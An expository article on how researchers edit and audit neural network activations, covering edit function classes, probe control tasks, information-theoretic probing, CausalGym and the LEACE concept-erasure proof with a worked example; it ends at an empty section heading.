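# Expressive and auditable edits to neural network activations

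## What an internal edit is and what it means to audit one

An internal edit is a change to the intermediate results a neural network computes during a single run. The network's stored weights stay the same, and the rest of the computation continues from the new values. Researchers use edits to remove a concept such as gender from what a network computes, to steer what a language model writes, or to find out what part of a network does.

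An edit can be as simple as adding the same list of numbers to the network's activations on every run, or it can be a second neural network that sits in the middle of the first and rewrites the activations passing through it. A more flexible edit can in principle do more, but it is harder to establish what it did. Researchers have not agreed on how flexible an edit can be before its results stop being informative.

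### Activations, layers and edits

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation and written h, for each token at each layer. An activation with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space.

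Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time. It multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Later layers work from the running total h, so a change to h at one layer can affect everything after it.

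An edit, or intervention, replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and token with g(h). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines it as fixing the chosen activations to given values "while the rest of the network operates as usual". In an experiment for *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) gave BERT, an early language model, sentences with a missing verb, such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The model should prefer "locks" to "lock" because the subject is singular. The researchers then changed the activation at the blank to encode a plural subject. If the model now prefers "lock", that is evidence that it uses the information about grammatical number encoded there.

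### The classes of edit

The function class of an edit is the set of functions the researcher may choose g from. The table lists the main classes, roughly from least to most flexible, and how many numbers describe one edit in each. The last column gives this count for activations with 4,096 entries.

| Edit | Formula for g(h) | Numbers that describe it | With d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | h + v | d | 4,096 |
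| Project out a direction | h − (u·h)u, with u of length 1 | d − 1 | 4,095 |
| General affine map | Ah + b | d² + d | 16,781,312 |
| Swap in rotated coordinates | Rᵀ[(I − Π)Rh + ΠRs] | k(d − k) for k swapped coordinates | 4,095 for k = 1 |
| Kernel method | h + Σ K(h, hᵢ)cᵢ, summed over n stored examples | 2nd | 81,920,000 for n = 10,000 |
| Swap through an invertible network | φ⁻¹[(I − Π)φ(h) + Πφ(s)] | all the weights of φ | depends on depth and width |
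| Unrestricted MLP | W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ | 2dm + m + d for m hidden units | 134,238,208 for m = 16,384 |

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas projecting out a direction removes however much of that direction each activation contains. Researchers sometimes use one vector for both edits. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) discuss a well-known study of how language models refuse requests, in which researchers added a "refusal" vector to activations and separately projected it out. The vector's length affects only the addition. Both edits worked, but Yao and colleagues argue that success with one is not automatically evidence about the other.

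An affine map multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector, and both of these edits are special cases of it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that when activations have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlation between directions, projecting out the concept vector is the smallest affine change that removes all linear correlation with the concept. Real activations do not meet these conditions, and a general affine map can correct for that, unlike a plain projection.

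The swap combines activations from two runs of the network on different inputs. The matrix R rotates the first activation, h, into new coordinates, Π selects k of them, and the edit replaces their values with the corresponding values from the second activation, s. Rᵀ then rotates the result back. With s fixed, the formula is an affine map of h. The swap is more expressive than a single affine map because the second run supplies a different constant each time. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) gives this formula for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns R by gradient descent.

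The remaining classes are not restricted to straight lines and flat subspaces. A kernel K measures how similar h is to each stored example, and the edit mixes correction vectors cᵢ in proportion to those similarities, so activations in different regions can move in different directions. An invertible network φ replaces the rotation R with a curved change of coordinates. It has to be invertible so that the edited values can be converted back to the original coordinates for the next layer. The MLP doesn't have to be invertible, and with enough hidden units it can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. It can therefore approximate any other edit in the table, provided it also receives s when that edit depends on s.

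The count of numbers in an edit is only a rough guide to how easily a person can check it. The directions in which the change g(h) − h can point also matter. A fixed vector always changes h in the same way, and a projection changes it only along u, so someone checking either edit has one direction to study. An MLP can change each activation in a different direction, and a person can't tell from its form which directions those are.

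### Edits through a sparse autoencoder

An edit through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not fit neatly into the table. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, plus an error. Its encoder computes a strength zⱼ for each dictionary vector dⱼ, and most strengths are zero. The encoder is nonlinear because it sets small values to zero, but the sum that rebuilds the activation is linear. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) therefore places SAEs somewhere between linear and nonlinear methods.

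*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a typical formula. To copy a chosen set J of dictionary entries from a donor activation s into h, one computes

g(h) = h + λ Σ [zⱼ(s) − zⱼ(h)] dⱼ, summed over the entries j in J

Here λ sets the strength of the edit. The edit keeps the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The size of the change depends nonlinearly on h, but its direction is always a linear combination of the listed vectors. With five vectors listed, the change lies in a space of at most five dimensions, however large the dictionary is. An auditor can therefore inspect the vectors in a way that they can't inspect the weights of an MLP, though the list alone doesn't show whether each vector means what its label suggests.

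### Three questions for an audit

An audit checks whether an edit changed its target, changed nothing else, and worked through a route the network itself uses. An edit can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

Canby and colleagues use the term completeness for how far an edit changed its target. They measure it with a probe, which is a classifier trained to read a concept from activations. If the edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one, a complete edit would make the probe assign "plural" a probability of 1. Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's actual output and that goal, so a probability of 0.8 for "plural" gives a completeness of 0.8. If the edit should remove the concept altogether, the goal is equal probabilities for all values.

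The check for side effects is similar. In the sentence about the boy and the keys, an edit to the number of "boy" should not change the number of "keys". A second probe reads the number of "keys" before and after the edit, and the smaller the difference between the two readings, the higher the edit selectivity. Canby and colleagues scale the score so that 1 means no change. However, the score covers only the concepts that someone thought to test, and this experiment tested only one.

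The timing of the measurement also matters, because a check made only at the moment of an edit can miss how much of its effect is temporary. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited world models, which are networks that predict how a game will look next and then use their own predictions as input. In one of these, copying in the activation from a real observation raised accuracy on the game's terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit.

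The route is the hardest part to check, because an edit can produce exactly the predicted output for the wrong reason. For example, a unit in a later layer might stay at zero on all real text but make plural verbs more likely when active. An edit that pushes h far enough outside its usual range could switch that unit on. The verb would then flip as predicted, even though the model never uses that unit to carry information about number in real sentences. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edits push activations outside their natural range, and built synthetic examples in which this switched on hidden pathways while the output still seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. It also describes side effects that stay dormant on the inputs a researcher happens to test.

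An edit can push activations outside their natural range without causing a problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) separates harmless divergence, in directions that later layers ignore, from pernicious divergence, which produces the intended behaviour through a mechanism the unedited model never uses. It also explains that the two are hard to tell apart in a real network because nobody has a list of edits that succeeded for the right reason to compare a new edit with.

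### Proof and test

The answer to an audit can be a proof or a test. The two differ in how many readers they cover, where a reader is anything that might extract the concept from the activation, such as a probe or a later layer of the network.

*LEACE* (2023) gives the standard example of a proof about an edit. It provides a formula for an affine edit after which no linear classifier can predict the chosen concept better than a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. The proof covers every possible linear classifier, so none have to be trained to check the result.

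The proof has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear reader such as an MLP may still recover the concept. The network is itself a nonlinear reader, so it may also use the concept, and *LEACE* rules this out only if the class of readers in the proof is expressive enough relative to the model. The guarantee also holds exactly only for the data used to estimate the edit, and new data can deviate from it. Finally, a proof of erasure doesn't show that the edit will steer the model as intended. *Representation Surgery* (2024) observes that erasing toxicity may stop a model from telling toxic and non-toxic text apart without making it write only non-toxic text.

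A test can be used on any edit, including those for which no proof exists. If a probe recovers a concept that an edit was supposed to remove, the edit has failed. But a test cannot prove that an edit succeeded, because a better probe might recover the concept even when every probe tried has failed. Canby and colleagues trained both linear and MLP probes, on different data from those they used to construct the edits. They also balanced the data so that the grammatical number of the subject was independent of that of the nearby noun, since otherwise a probe for one might partly rely on the other.

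### The linear representation hypothesis

Much of the appeal of affine edits comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If the hypothesis holds, an edit along the right direction is enough, and the extra flexibility of a kernel or an MLP is unnecessary.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three versions of the hypothesis. In the first, the difference between paired words such as "king" and "queen" always points the same way. In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves others alone. They then show when the third version holds. A language model chooses its next word by comparing the final activation h with a vector γ for each word, and the log-odds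 between two words equal h·(γ₁ − γ₀). Adding cv to h shifts those log-odds by c times v·(γ₁ − γ₀). If v has a positive product with the king–queen difference and a zero product with the English–French difference, then adding this single vector is a complete and selective edit. It makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and has no effect on the choice between "king" and the French "roi".

That result applies to the last layer, where the model chooses a word directly from the activation. Lee and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing about the middle layers, where experiments most often find linear structure and steering tends to work best. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.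 The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the concept in a given counterexample.

How well a linear probe detects a concept depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is testable only for a named model, layer, concept and dataset. Even then, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and an edit is needed to show that the network uses it. Many papers skip this step and assume linearity to justify a linear method. Barez and colleagues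 treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right on this evidence.

### The trade-off as a hypothesis

If some concepts are not directions, an affine edit may miss part of them, and a more flexible edit might reach the rest. According to Davies and Khakzar, a more powerful edit may in theory be more complete, but it may also do more damage to everything else, with fewer guarantees about that damage. Sutter and colleagues raise a related concern, arguing that once researchers drop the assumption of linearity, they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

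This expectation is plausible but needs testing. One way is to fit several classes of edit to the same task, as *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) does with a fixed vector, a full linear map and an MLP. If the linear map did better than the vector, that would show that the right change depends on the input, and a further gain from the MLP would show that the dependence is nonlinear.

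So far, more flexible edits have not consistently done better. In Canby and colleagues' experiments on BERT, nonlinear edits balanced completeness and selectivity better in the early and middle layers, and linear edits did so in the later ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues compared ten fitted editors on each combination of three world models and three tasks, and measured how much of each correction lasted. An MLP gave the best lasting result in one of the nine combinations. This is a limited test of flexibility, because the MLP could only choose how to mix a fixed set of correction vectors, and many of the differences were too small to be reliable. Copying in the whole activation from a real observation, which requires no learning, beat the best fitted editor in eight of the nine combinations, so better corrections were available than those the editors learned from the training data.

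The same study suggests that an editor's training matters as well as its class of function. Yao, Wang and colleagues kept the form of one of their affine editors but trained it on the model's next four predictions instead of only the current one. Its lasting effect improved on several tasks, most clearly in one model's simulation of balancing a pole on a cart.

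## Probe capacity and control tasks

Before researchers argued over how flexible an edit may be, they had a similar argument about probes. Suppose a probe predicts a word's part of speech from an activation and is right 97% of the time. The network may have computed the part of speech and stored it in the activation. Or the activation may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from its training examples which part of speech each word usually has. A more flexible probe can learn more of the task by itself.

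### A task with random answers

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on a second task with random answers, which they called a control task. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that newer models have since replaced.

In the real task, the probe had to give each word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping the tags about as frequent as in real text. Every occurrence of a word then had the same tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" drew "adverb", it was an adverb everywhere. They trained a fresh probe on the random tags, tested it on new sentences and subtracted:

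probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent random tags, so Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a probe could predict them correctly only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

The second task was dependency edge prediction, in which the probe must find which word each word depends on grammatically. In "the boy sleeps", for example, "boy" depends on "sleeps". The answer is a position in the sentence, so a random tag would not work as a control. Instead, the control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

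Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with MLPs that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations through a matrix. The table below shows the results for ELMo's first layer in percent. Small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
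|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the MLPs scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe, but they were more than 20 points better at memorising random tags. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. On dependency edges, the smaller MLP scored higher on the random rules than on real grammar.

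The flexible probes did not need all their capacity. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of the smaller part-of-speech MLP from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real task fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, did not reliably help. For dependency edges, an MLP remained the most accurate probe even after tuning, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that ELMo contained some syntactic information that a bilinear probe could not extract, and they accepted that a researcher might choose an MLP for this task.

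Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut. Because the same kind of probe memorises random tags better from one layer than from another, control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe.

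### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that researchers should prefer weak probes. They argued that a probe estimates mutual information, the number of bits that an activation R reveals about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average prediction loss of a probe q, written H_q(T | R), is never smaller. It exceeds H(T | R) by the average divergence between the probe's predictions and the true probabilities, which cannot be negative. Therefore

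I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the information that the activations carry about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English parts of speech, the label entropy H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best MLP on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carried an estimated 3.38 bits or more. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations contain the concept or the probe learned it, because a probe can learn to predict the label from the activations only if they carry information about it.

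Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag in every sentence, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

The MLP often mislabelled the "Systems" in a company name as plural, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP itself was combining separate cues for "plural" and "name". Pimentel and colleagues replied that the MLP was more accurate overall, so anyone relying on the linear probe would misread the activations more often.

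They proposed controlling the activations instead of using random labels. A control function c removes the context from an activation, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the word, and the gain is I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)). With fixed vectors from fastText, an older method that gives each word one vector, BERT did better on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on dependency labels in all eleven, by at most 12% of the total uncertainty. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) then argued that controlling the labels and controlling the activations are equivalent ways to select a probe if the control is random.

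The mutual-information view is of limited use, however. If BERT gives every sentence a different set of activations, then in principle one can recover the sentence from them, so they carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues themselves concluded that a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. They recommended studying how easily a probe can extract the information instead. Their argument about information is correct, but ease of extraction seems to me the decisive point, because an auditor wants to know what the network's later layers can readily use, and measuring that requires some limit on the probe.

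### Two ways to charge for complexity

Two proposals from 2020 kept the powerful probes but counted their complexity as a cost. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, treated accuracy and simplicity as separate goals. They trained many linear probes, each with a weight matrix W, to minimise

−Σ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

The first term is the prediction loss. The second is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is small when W has few nonzero singular values or when they are all small. Raising λ produces simpler and usually less accurate probes. Plotting accuracy against complexity gives a frontier of probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under this frontier, within a fixed range of complexity, summarises how well probes of different complexities can predict the labels from a set of activations. For MLPs, the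 researchers measured complexity by how well a probe of the same design could fit its training data with the labels shuffled.

They also showed why neither accuracy nor simplicity works alone as a goal. Searching only for the most accurate probe is ordinary language engineering, while searching only for the simplest favours one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity. This was partly because of the task, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary already gives the right answer 86% of the time in English. When they had probes recover the full grammatical tree of an English sentence, BERT scored an area of 0.57 against 0.40 for fastText.

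Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined accuracy and complexity in one number. Imagine that two people both have the activations, only one has the labels, and that person must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because it predicts most labels, but the receiver needs the probe too, so its cost counts. One version, the variational code, charges for the weights θ explicitly:

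L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that both people agreed on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the KL term is the cost of moving from one to the other. The online code avoids sending weights. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, and repeat with a larger training set:

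L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | their activations)

A probe that needs many examples predicts the early blocks badly and so produces a long message.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task. At ELMo's embedding layer, which represents words without context, an MLP scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so the random tags seemed better encoded when judged by accuracy. The variational code needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones at this layer, and 85 and 470 kilobits at the next. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs tested at the embedding layer, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten.

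Description length also answers part of the mutual-information objection. The average saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information, but a pattern saves less if it takes a complicated probe to exploit it. The measure still depends on choices. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues pointed out that one can pick an α that favours the probes one likes. The online code has no such prior, but its result depends on the training procedure the two people agree on. Researchers still use the approach. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes and reports that online coding usually gives much tighter estimates, although Voita and Titov had found close agreement.

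### A result that strained the control task

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which probe selectivity contradicted another standard test. Their probe had no classifier on top. They gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, a sentence and one of its words, and had it output the word's tag as the next token. Training left GPT-2's weights fixed and adjusted only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens before the input, which served as a learned instruction.

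The other test reset GPT-2's weights to random values. Such a network has learned nothing about grammar, so a probe that still does well must itself have learned the task. The table gives accuracy in percent for the prompted probe and two ordinary probes.

| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, reset GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
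| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the reset network, the prompted probe scored barely above the 12.58% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. This suggests the prefix learned very little on its own. On the trained network, however, the prompted probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which gave it the lowest selectivity of the three probes, at 19.80 compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for logistic regression.

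Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the control task's assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. All three probes did much worse on these tags when reading the reset network, whereas their accuracy should be about the same for any network if the assumption held. This confirms that control accuracy measures the probe and the network together, as the difference between ELMo's layers had suggested.

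The prompted probe's low score on a GPT-2 with randomly reset weights may be weak evidence of how much the probe can memorise when the network is intact. Its prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so resetting the weights damages the probe as well as the activations. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning.

### Control tasks in 2025 and 2026

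Control tasks remain standard practice. Barez and colleagues recommend that every probing study report them, use the least expressive probe that will do, and follow up with an edit to check whether the network uses the information the probe finds. In a typical application, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) trained MLP probes on BERT and a small Llama model for five tasks, and accuracy was clearly lower with random labels in all five.

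Other recent results show how much probe selectivity depends on the choice of control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure throughout the training of two language models. The random control labels could be predicted from word identity, which a linear probe could easily decode, whereas the real labels depended on context. The same study probed for properties of short word sequences, using test sequences that never occurred in the probe's training data. The control probe could not rely on memorised labels and scored below zero on a measure of fit, so selectivity was higher than the real probe's own score. Selectivity can therefore mislead when it is reported without the real and control scores.

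Researchers now also design controls for shortcuts other than word identity. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written-out reasoning and copied each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They then trained linear probes to predict which copied activations would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One control assigned a single random label to all activations at the same position, so a probe could predict the labels only by detecting position. A second control shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels.

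Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a successful activation above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the real probes averaged 0.836, which was 0.221 above the first control and 0.284 above the second. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the differences were 0.197 and 0.263. Position therefore explains some of the probes' success, but far from all of it.

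*Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar idea for networks trained on tasks such as parity. It swapped whole label sequences between inputs. The control probes scored no better than position alone allowed, while the real probes on parity were almost perfect. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned random answers to multiple-choice questions to compare two places in models that process images and text. Selectivity was above 25 points where the model produces its answer and below 10 at an intermediate stage. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, argues that word-based controls don't apply to that task because a token's identifier alone does not give the answer.

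A control can also prevent a false claim. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe on a Llama model placed the right colour of an object among its top ten predictions 82% of the time. With control labels, it scored 88%. Real and control scores were statistically indistinguishable in all six models tested, so the probe gave no evidence that the activations held the colour. Adding a vector to the activations could still steer most of the models on this task, so a failed probe does not prove that an edit will fail.

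### Random labels for edits

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, carried the control task over from probes to edits. Their benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks for Pythia, a family of openly available language models. In one task, the model reads "The author near the senators" and should continue with "is". The edit is a swap of a single coordinate. It copies the value along one direction a, a vector of length 1, from the activation s in a run on "The authors near the senators":

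g(h) = h + (a·s − a·h)a

If the edit works, the model should now give "are" a higher probability than "is". Arora and colleagues measured the effect as a log odds-ratio, which is 0 when the edit has no effect. If the edit changes the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of "is" to 9 to 1 in favor of "are", the odds have changed by a factor of 81, and the score is the natural logarithm of 81, or about 4.4.

The comparison covered seven ways to choose the vector *a*. One uses the weight vector of a linear probe as *a*. Another, the difference-in-means method, subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other. Neither method uses the model's output. DAS instead trains *a* so that the edited model produces the desired word.

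For the control, Arora and colleagues kept the two classes of sentence but replaced the words to be predicted with "dog" and "give". In a task about gender, for instance, "dog" replaced "he" and "give" replaced "she". No grammatical mechanism links gender to these words. They used each method to choose a new direction for the arbitrary words, then subtracted that direction's effect from the effect on the real task. They call the difference selectivity, but it does not measure damage to other concepts, so "control-adjusted effect" is a clearer name.

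On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, DAS had the strongest raw effect, at 9.95, compared with 3.42 for the probe and 2.91 for difference-in-means. After the adjustment, DAS fell to 2.48, the probe rose to 3.79 and difference-in-means barely changed, at 2.85. The adjusted score can exceed the raw one if an edit pushes the arbitrary words slightly the wrong way. The probe had a higher adjusted score than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters.

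All of these edits have the same formula and the same number of adjustable values, so the function class can't explain the gap. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's output during training. DAS found effects even in an untrained model.

The control thus detects a method that can make a network produce almost any output its training objective rewards, but it doesn't show whether a particular edit is sound. Because the control fits a new direction, two DAS directions with equal effects on "is" and "are" would get the same deduction, even if only one of them worked through a route the model normally uses. An edit could also pass by activating a dormant pathway that affects verbs but not "dog" or "give". The control also doesn't measure side effects on other concepts, which require a separate test of edit selectivity.

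The subtraction also has the weakness that Li and colleagues found in probes, since the control score depends on the network as well as the method. From the 410-million-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the raw effect of DAS barely changed (10.24 to 9.95), but its adjusted effect fell from 3.96 to 2.48. DAS may find worse directions for real grammar in the larger model, or larger networks may offer more ways to make the model output an arbitrary word. CausalGym tested only edits along a single direction and left multi-dimensional and nonlinear edits to later work.

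## Affine erasure and what it proves

A control task can catch only the failures its designer thought to look for. The affine edit LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) instead comes with a proof that no linear reader can recover the erased concept, a property called linear guardedness. Belrose and colleagues derived the edit in *LEACE* and also proved that it changes the activations less than any other affine edit that achieves linear guardedness.

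### Guardedness, equal means and zero covariance

Suppose each activation h has a label Z for a concept such as gender. A linear predictor computes one score per class as b + Mh. Linear guardedness means that, for any convex loss, such as squared error or log loss, no choice of b and M achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses.

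Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation or, equivalently, when every entry of h has zero covariance with the label.

The step from equal means to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Take any linear predictor and look at its loss L on the examples of one class z:

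E[L(b + Mh, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + M·E[h | Z = z], z)

The right-hand side is the loss from always giving the average prediction for that class. Because the predictor is linear, that average is its prediction for the class's mean activation. If every class has the same mean μ, the average prediction is b + Mμ for every class, which is a constant guess. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

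The proof of the reverse direction starts from the best constant predictor under log loss, which gives each class i a probability equal to its frequency pᵢ. At this predictor, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for class i is pᵢ(μ − μᵢ), where μ is the overall mean and μᵢ is the class mean. If some class mean differs from μ, this gradient is not zero, and a small change to the weights produces a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant one.

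If Zᵢ is 1 for members of class i and 0 for everyone else, then Cov(h, Zᵢ) = pᵢ(μᵢ − μ), which is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. An auditor can therefore compare a few averages instead of searching over infinitely many linear classifiers.

### The formula

Let D be the cross-covariance matrix, which holds the covariance of each entry of h with each entry of the label. After an affine edit g(h) = Ah + b, the cross-covariance is AD, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness if and only if AD = 0, meaning A sends every column of D to zero.

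Many matrices meet this condition, including the zero matrix, which destroys everything else in the activation too. LEACE picks the one with the smallest expected squared change, E‖g(h) − h‖²:

g(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ), with W = C^(−1/2)

Here C is the covariance matrix of h, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WD. The edit first subtracts the mean and multiplies by W, which whitens the activation so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated. Q then picks out the part that correlates with the concept, W⁻¹ converts that part back to the original coordinates, and the edit subtracts it from h. If C has no inverse, the edit uses a pseudoinverse instead. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the same edit minimises the change under every squared distance that an inner product defines, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how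 to weight the entries.

When the concept has two values, D amounts to a single column δ, parallel to the difference between the class means, and the formula becomes

g(h) = h − δ · [δᵀC⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀC⁻¹δ]

An auditor then has just two directions to study. The change always points along δ, and its size depends on the value of h along C⁻¹δ.

### A worked example

Take activations with two entries, x₁ and x₂, that have zero mean and the covariance matrix

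C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

Two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1, have mean activations (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the cross-covariance δ is (1, 0). Only x₁ covaries with the concept.

The inverse of C is ⅓ · [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. This gives δᵀC⁻¹ = (2/3, −1/3) and δᵀC⁻¹δ = 2/3, and dividing the first by the second gives (1, −1/2). LEACE therefore subtracts x₁ − x₂/2 from the first entry and leaves the second alone:

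(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

The expected squared change is the variance of x₁ − x₂/2, which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An orthogonal projection would delete the first entry and return (0, x₂), and its expected squared change would be the variance of x₁, which is 2.

Both edits achieve linear guardedness because x₂ has zero covariance with the concept. LEACE changes the activations less on average because x₁ and x₂ are correlated. The best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ is x₂/2, and LEACE replaces x₁ with this estimate instead of zero. An orthogonal projection finds the nearest point on a given line or plane, but the condition AD = 0 constrains only what the edit must remove, so LEACE can project onto a different line or plane.

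The two results contain the same information, since x₂ determines both. A new linear classifier with no penalty on its weights would do equally well on either. The choice matters inside a running network because the later layers keep the weights they learned on activations in which x₁ and x₂ rise and fall together.

### Effects on real models

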